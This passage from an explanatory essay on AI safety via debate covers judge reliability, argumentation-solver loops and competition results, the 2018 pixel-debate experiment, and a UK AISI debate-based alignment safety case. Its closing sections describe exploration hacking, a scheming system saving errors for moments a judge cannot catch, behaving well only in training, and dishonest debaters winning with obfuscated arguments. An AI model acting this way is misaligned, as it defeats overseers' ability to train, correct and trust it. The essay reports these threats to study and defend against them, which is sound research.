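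A claim with low sensitivity can still be hard to defend, as the example with N shows. Defender's claim is a pure "there exists" claim with sensitivity 1 at every level, but she has to factor N to answer the subclaims correctly. Challenger's claim that no factor exists has sensitivity 2 at each of about 1,000 levels. If the debaters choose a limit that keeps the number of debates practical, neither player can defend a claim under the sampling rules. The judge then learns nothing about f, which is still better than the wrong verdict in the original game.

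A weaker claim would be much easier to check. Suppose Alice says only that Defender has a reply to more than half of Challenger's settings, and puts the share at two-thirds. If at most half actually have a reply, checking one random setting from those she says have one will expose the error about a quarter of the time, however many variables there are. Skeptical acceptance has no such margin, because a single preferred extension without f refutes it.

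The figure 2^m applies to players who learn about a setting only by testing it. In an actual framework, the players can also read the attacks, and a single clause may rule out many settings at once. The calculation therefore shows that sampling does not help, but it does not show that every method must take 2^m steps.

### What the judge has to get right

We can usually see only a human judge's answers, not how the judge arrives at them. Interactive proofs with a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, but they need the code of the computation they check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem behind them fails when some steps are a black box of this kind. Debate replaces the missing code with an opponent who looks for errors. Li and colleagues think that going beyond their bound would require giving up the black-box assumption in some way,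 but they consider it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, as interactive proofs would require.

In all three protocols, the verdict on one small claim also decides a debate about a large one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules for human debaters that do the same. Each round narrows the dispute to one objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues adopted this structure because dishonest debaters in free discussion kept steering away from the weak parts of their arguments.

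This works only if the judge's verdict on the last claim does not depend on how the debate reached it. In the proofs, the human answers at the bottom of the tree determine whether the claims above them are true. If a person would accept the same bottom claim after one debate and reject it after another, the claims above it have no fixed truth value, and Bob has no error to trace down the tree. Human judges may find it hard to judge the last claim independently of the debate, since they often need the earlier rounds to understand what it means. Debaters must also be consistent. In prover-estimator debate, Alice must supply the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she cannot adapt it to the line of questioning.

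The judge also has to decide what a lack of objections means. Barnes and colleagues tell judges that if a debate ends early because no objections are left in dispute, they should assume nobody had an obvious objection to the remaining claims. More generally, their judges treat an argument as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, so a debater with an obfuscated argument wins. If the judge instead distrusted every long argument, honest debaters with long arguments would lose. The sensitivity limit is a compromise in which the judge rejects only arguments that a few false steps could overturn.

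Finally, the judge can be wrong. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect. The sampling protocol needs even greater accuracy. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a dishonest Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice loses about as often, and her chance of getting through 4,700 debates without a loss is below 1%. The judge's error rate therefore has to be well below ρ^−d for Alice's record of wins and losses to show whether she is honest.

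Repeating the debate does not remove errors that many people share. A dishonest Alice could look for ways to split her claim that end in questions people reliably get wrong, and then every verdict would favour her. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers to even a small set of questions.

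## How the search is done in practice: argumentation solvers and trained debaters

Solvers are programs that decide questions about argumentation frameworks. To decide skeptical acceptance, a solver plays both sides of the acceptance game until one side provably has no move left, so it doesn't need to rely on two players who may search badly.

### One program for both players

Many argumentation solvers leave the search to a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Each call answers one "there exists" question. Skeptical acceptance generally takes several calls, which *Complexity-Sensitive Decision Procedures for Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2014) arranges in a loop.

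The formula has one variable per argument, which is true when the argument is in the set. For every attack of u on v, the formula requires that u and v are not both in the set and that, if v is in it, some attacker of u is too. The solutions are exactly the admissible sets. To decide whether an argument a is skeptically accepted, the loop then works as follows:

1. Look for an admissible set that attacks a. If there is one, the answer is no.
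2. Look for an admissible set S without a. If there is none, the answer is yes.
3. Look for a larger admissible set that still lacks a, and put it in place of S. Repeat until there is none.
4. Look for any admissible set larger than S. If there is none, S is a preferred extension without a, so the answer is no.
5. Otherwise, require all later candidates to contain at least one argument outside S, and go back to step 2.

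Steps 2 and 3 choose Challenger's move, and step 4 looks for Defender's reply. The reply always contains a, because step 3 has ruled out larger sets without it. The constraint in step 5 excludes S and all its subsets, which can't be preferred extensions because Defender's reply is larger than all of them.

Here is one possible run on frameworks A and B, with f as the argument in question:

| What the SAT solver looks for | Result in framework A | Result in framework B |
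|---|---|---|
| An admissible set that attacks f | none | none |
| An admissible set without f | the empty set | the empty set |
| A larger one without f | {x} | {x} |
| A larger one without f | none | none |
| Any larger admissible set | {x, y′, f} | {x, f} |
| One without f, with some argument other than x | {x′} | {x′} |
| A larger one without f | none | none |
| Any larger admissible set | {x′, y, f} | none, so the answer is no |
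| One without f, with some argument other than x and some argument other than x′ | none, so the answer is yes | |

The order depends on which solutions the SAT solver happens to find. In framework B, the search could have gone straight from the empty set to {x′} and ended after five calls instead of eight.

When the answer is yes, the replies from step 4 form a complete strategy for Defender. In framework A, Defender can reply to {x} with {x, y′, f}, to {x′} with {x′, y, f}, and to the empty set with either one. A transcript would show only one of these replies. When the answer is no, the solver ends with a single move by Challenger and a proof that Defender has no reply to it, so nobody has to assume that Defender searched well.

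The loop makes at most one pass per preferred extension. If two different sets from step 3 lay inside the same preferred extension, their union would be admissible and would not contain *a*, so step 3 would have enlarged at least one of them. But the number of passes can still be large. If a framework encodes a true formula in which Challenger sets 20 variables, each pass rules out only one complete setting, and the loop needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 passes. Dvořák and colleagues note that an exponential number of calls is unavoidable in the worst case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

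### How often the loop has to repeat

Dvořák and colleagues implemented the loop in the solver CEGARTIX and compared it with ASPARTIX, which translates the whole question into one large logic program. They generated frameworks of 60 to 200 arguments, some with random attacks and some with attacks only between neighbours on a grid, and allowed five minutes per query. On skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, ASPARTIX timed out on 28 queries and CEGARTIX on none. On the random frameworks, the two usually finished within a few seconds of each other.

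The number of passes mattered more on larger grids, which had 300 to 1,000 arguments. When CEGARTIX searched through admissible sets, as in the steps above, it timed out on 305 of 9,600 queries. In 130 queries it made more than 40 passes through the loop, and those queries averaged 1,179 passes.

A second version searched only complete extensions, which are admissible sets that contain every argument they defend. This is safe because every preferred extension is complete. It can also save work. In Framework B, {x} attacks both c₁ and c₂, so it defends f, and every complete extension that contains x also contains f. This leaves Challenger only the empty set and {x′} as candidates.

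With complete extensions, CEGARTIX settled every query on the large grids in step 1 or in the first search of step 2. Either some admissible set attacked the argument, or every complete extension contained it. An argument in every complete extension belongs to the grounded extension, which is easy to compute. None of these queries needed a reply from Defender, so the fast times give little evidence of how quickly CEGARTIX settles queries that do need one.

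### Two moves against one in the solver competitions

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) gives a broader test. *ICCMA 2023*, by Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, reports results for 329 frameworks with between 100 and 2.5 million arguments. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, reports the 2025 results for 322 frameworks. In both years, solvers had 20 minutes of processor time per query.

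The table shows the scores of one solver, µ-toksia, on three problems. Each score is the average number of seconds per query, counting 2,400 seconds for each query the solver failed to solve, so lower is better.

| Problem | Moves | Solved in 2023, out of 329 | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a in some preferred extension? | 1 | 312 | 143.6 | 88.2 |
| Is a in every stable extension? | 1 | 296 | 271.2 | 106.2 |
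| Is a in every preferred extension? | 2 | 299 | 242.7 | 127.2 |

The two-move problem, which concerns preferred extensions, was slightly harder than credulous acceptance in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023, µ-toksia did slightly better on it than on the one-move problem about stable extensions, while another solver, Crustabri, solved 296 instances for preferred extensions and 303 for stable ones. In 2025, µ-toksia's score was about a fifth worse for preferred extensions than for stable ones, but the solver reducto scored better for preferred extensions (127.9 against 139.2, where lower is better).

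In 2023, the solvers settled 303 of the queries about preferred extensions, and the answer was no in 271 of them. A no can be easy to establish, for example by finding an admissible set that attacks the argument, so these results don't show that the second quantifier adds almost no computation.

Most of the 32 yes-answers were easy too. A separate track for inexact solvers included harper++, which answers yes if the argument is in the grounded extension and no otherwise, without searching for preferred extensions. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, it answered 300 queries about preferred extensions correctly, one more than µ-toksia solved in the main track. Its yes-answers are always right because every preferred extension contains the grounded one. It is wrong only on arguments like d in the Nixon example, which belong to every preferred extension but not to the grounded extension. At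 most three of the 303 settled queries can have involved such an argument.

The same shortcut did much worse on stable extensions, with 196 correct answers. One reason is that at least 101 of the frameworks had no stable extension, so every argument in them was skeptically accepted under stable semantics. In 2025, harper++ again did well on preferred extensions, with 304 correct answers out of 322. The organisers chose the query arguments at random, except for excluding some trivial cases, and this seldom produced an argument for which Defender needs different replies to different moves.

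### What the organisers could check

Like the judge in a debate, the competition organisers have to decide whether a solver's answer is right. In 2023, a solver that answered no had to name a preferred extension that did not contain the argument. Checking such a set requires another search, so Järvisalo and colleagues used a SAT solver to look for a larger complete extension. They then used a separate proof checker to verify the SAT solver's proof that none existed. Checking one framework took longer than they had first allowed, but all the extensions named for this problem passed.

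The 2025 rules also let a solver justify a "no" answer with an admissible set that attacks the argument. Apostolakis and colleagues could check such a set without searching for a larger one.

A solver that answered yes did not have to supply a certificate in either year. One possible certificate is Defender's replies with a proof that they cover every candidate, but this can be exponentially long. In 2023, the organisers instead tested the solvers beforehand on random frameworks of 10 to 50 arguments, which were small enough for a reference solver to list all the extensions. They assumed that the solvers would search large frameworks as reliably as small ones.

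In 2025, two solvers competed in a track where the frameworks change between queries and gave different results on one instance of skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics.

### Learning to play instead of searching everything

When a SAT solver finds no larger set, it has proved that none exists, whereas a trained debater that finds no reply may have missed one. Irving and colleagues still hope to approximate optimal play through self-play, the method used to train strong programs for Go, chess and shogi. They compare debate with AlphaZero, one such program, because two copies of it can play on from a disputed move until even a novice can count the score.

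A program can compute the winner of a Go game from the rules, but a person has to judge a debate about an ordinary question, and training may need more verdicts than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict these verdicts and checking its predictions against a person's verdicts on the same debates. If judging is easier than debating, this model can be less capable than the debaters.

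The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues point out that training could be unstable near the equilibrium. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, they get little practice against dishonest arguments, so they may forget how to answer them and lose when one next appears in training.

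### The pixel experiment of 2018

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters made competing claims about an image and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see only a few. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of alternation, because each extra pixel is both another move and another piece of evidence. Going from four pixels to six raised the classifier's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points without debate and 3.7 with it. Neither figure shows how much the classifier would gain from two more moves with the same evidence.

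The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. A single helper who knew the right digit and chose revealing pixels might have raised accuracy too, although a dishonest helper could have chosen pixels that misled the classifier. Pixels are also safer evidence than sentences, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not misstate its colour.

### Rounds and debater strength in language-model debates

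The same difficulty arises in experiments with language models. An extra round lets each debater respond once more, but it also gives the judge more to read. Testing the effect of alternation alone requires keeping the amount of text fixed while changing the number of replies. For example, each debater could write 600 words in one message, or three messages of 200 words with the opponent's replies in between. If the judge does better with three messages, the improvement cannot be due to a larger amount of text.

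Tests of debater strength need a similar control. One could keep the number and length of the messages fixed and let a debater choose the best of 16 drafts instead of sending the first. Strengthening only one side would mix up two effects, because a stronger honest debater should help the judge and a stronger dishonest one may do harm. The test should therefore strengthen both sides equally and measure whether the honest side's advantage grows.

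In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considered the evidence on debate limited. Most earlier experiments had used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and simple protocols with few levels of recursion. The basic questions UK AISI listed as open included whether debate measurably improves performance and whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium. The QuALITY experiments test whether a debater can quote a text the judge has not read, so they reveal less about debates in which every objection may need its own answer.

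### What training would have to achieve

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an outline of one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a data centre without an outside connection and sends back its results as research papers. The argument rests on four claims:

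1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below that level during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim comes closest to the assumption of optimal play. UK AISI divides it into three parts: models of realistic size must be able to play an equilibrium, training must have converged, and the resulting strategies must be good compared with every alternative, not just similar ones.

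Framework B shows how one of the last two parts can hold without the other. Suppose Challenger has learned to name {x}, and Defender answers with {x, f}. Challenger loses, but changing any one argument in its move doesn't help. Dropping x gives the empty set, which {x, f} also answers. Adding f breaks the rules, and adding anything else makes the set inadmissible. If training tries only changes of one argument, the debaters keep making the same moves, and their reward curve would look as if they had finished learning. Challenger could still win by naming {x′}, but that requires dropping x and adding x′ in the same step.

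Diminishing returns from training are therefore evidence only of a local equilibrium. As weak evidence that training could also find a global one, UK AISI cites a result for games small enough that all their strategies can be written in a table. In these games, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute an equilibrium in which one player commits first. Debate is too large for such a table, and UK AISI has no good evidence that ordinary training would avoid getting stuck in a local equilibrium.

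A capable model might also cause the problem itself. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce it. A debater might, for instance, never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The safety case therefore needs what UK AISI calls exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. UK AISI does not know how to obtain them but lists several ideas:

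- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Let a trusted model produce many attempts and take the best as a lower bound on what a debater should be able to achieve.
- Hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back.

The last idea resembles the solver's loop, which also fixes one side's move and searches for an answer to it. A failed solver search proves that no answer exists, but if Challenger has only one winning setting among 1,048,576, further training may miss it just as the original training did. UK AISI expects exploration guarantees to need new methods for examining the models' internals.

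### Training during deployment

Debaters who reach an equilibrium in training may still play differently on new questions, or behave well only during training. UK AISI proposes to keep training them during deployment, with a debate about every answer and action. A finished research paper would go through several more debates, and the company would use it only if it was judged true in all of them.

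This plan tolerates some errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, a run of 5,000 actions would contain five errors on average. UK AISI assumes that each error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming system could save its errors for moments when the judge cannot catch them. The company would have to show that successful sabotage takes far more than five bad actions, and that errors from separate runs cannot add up. The argument fails if one wrong action could be disastrous, since retraining would come too late.

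An average error rate is also weaker than the complexity theorem's guarantee, which covers every question in the class under optimal play. A system that is right 99.9% of the time could still fail on nearly all the questions that require the hardest searches, if those questions are rare enough. The second claim also requires a protocol that prevents debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, and judges without large systematic errors.

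*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety cases in established safety-critical industries guide efforts to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism by using debate as the training method and continuing it in deployment. But its authors judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they name the missing exploration guarantees as one of the main gaps.
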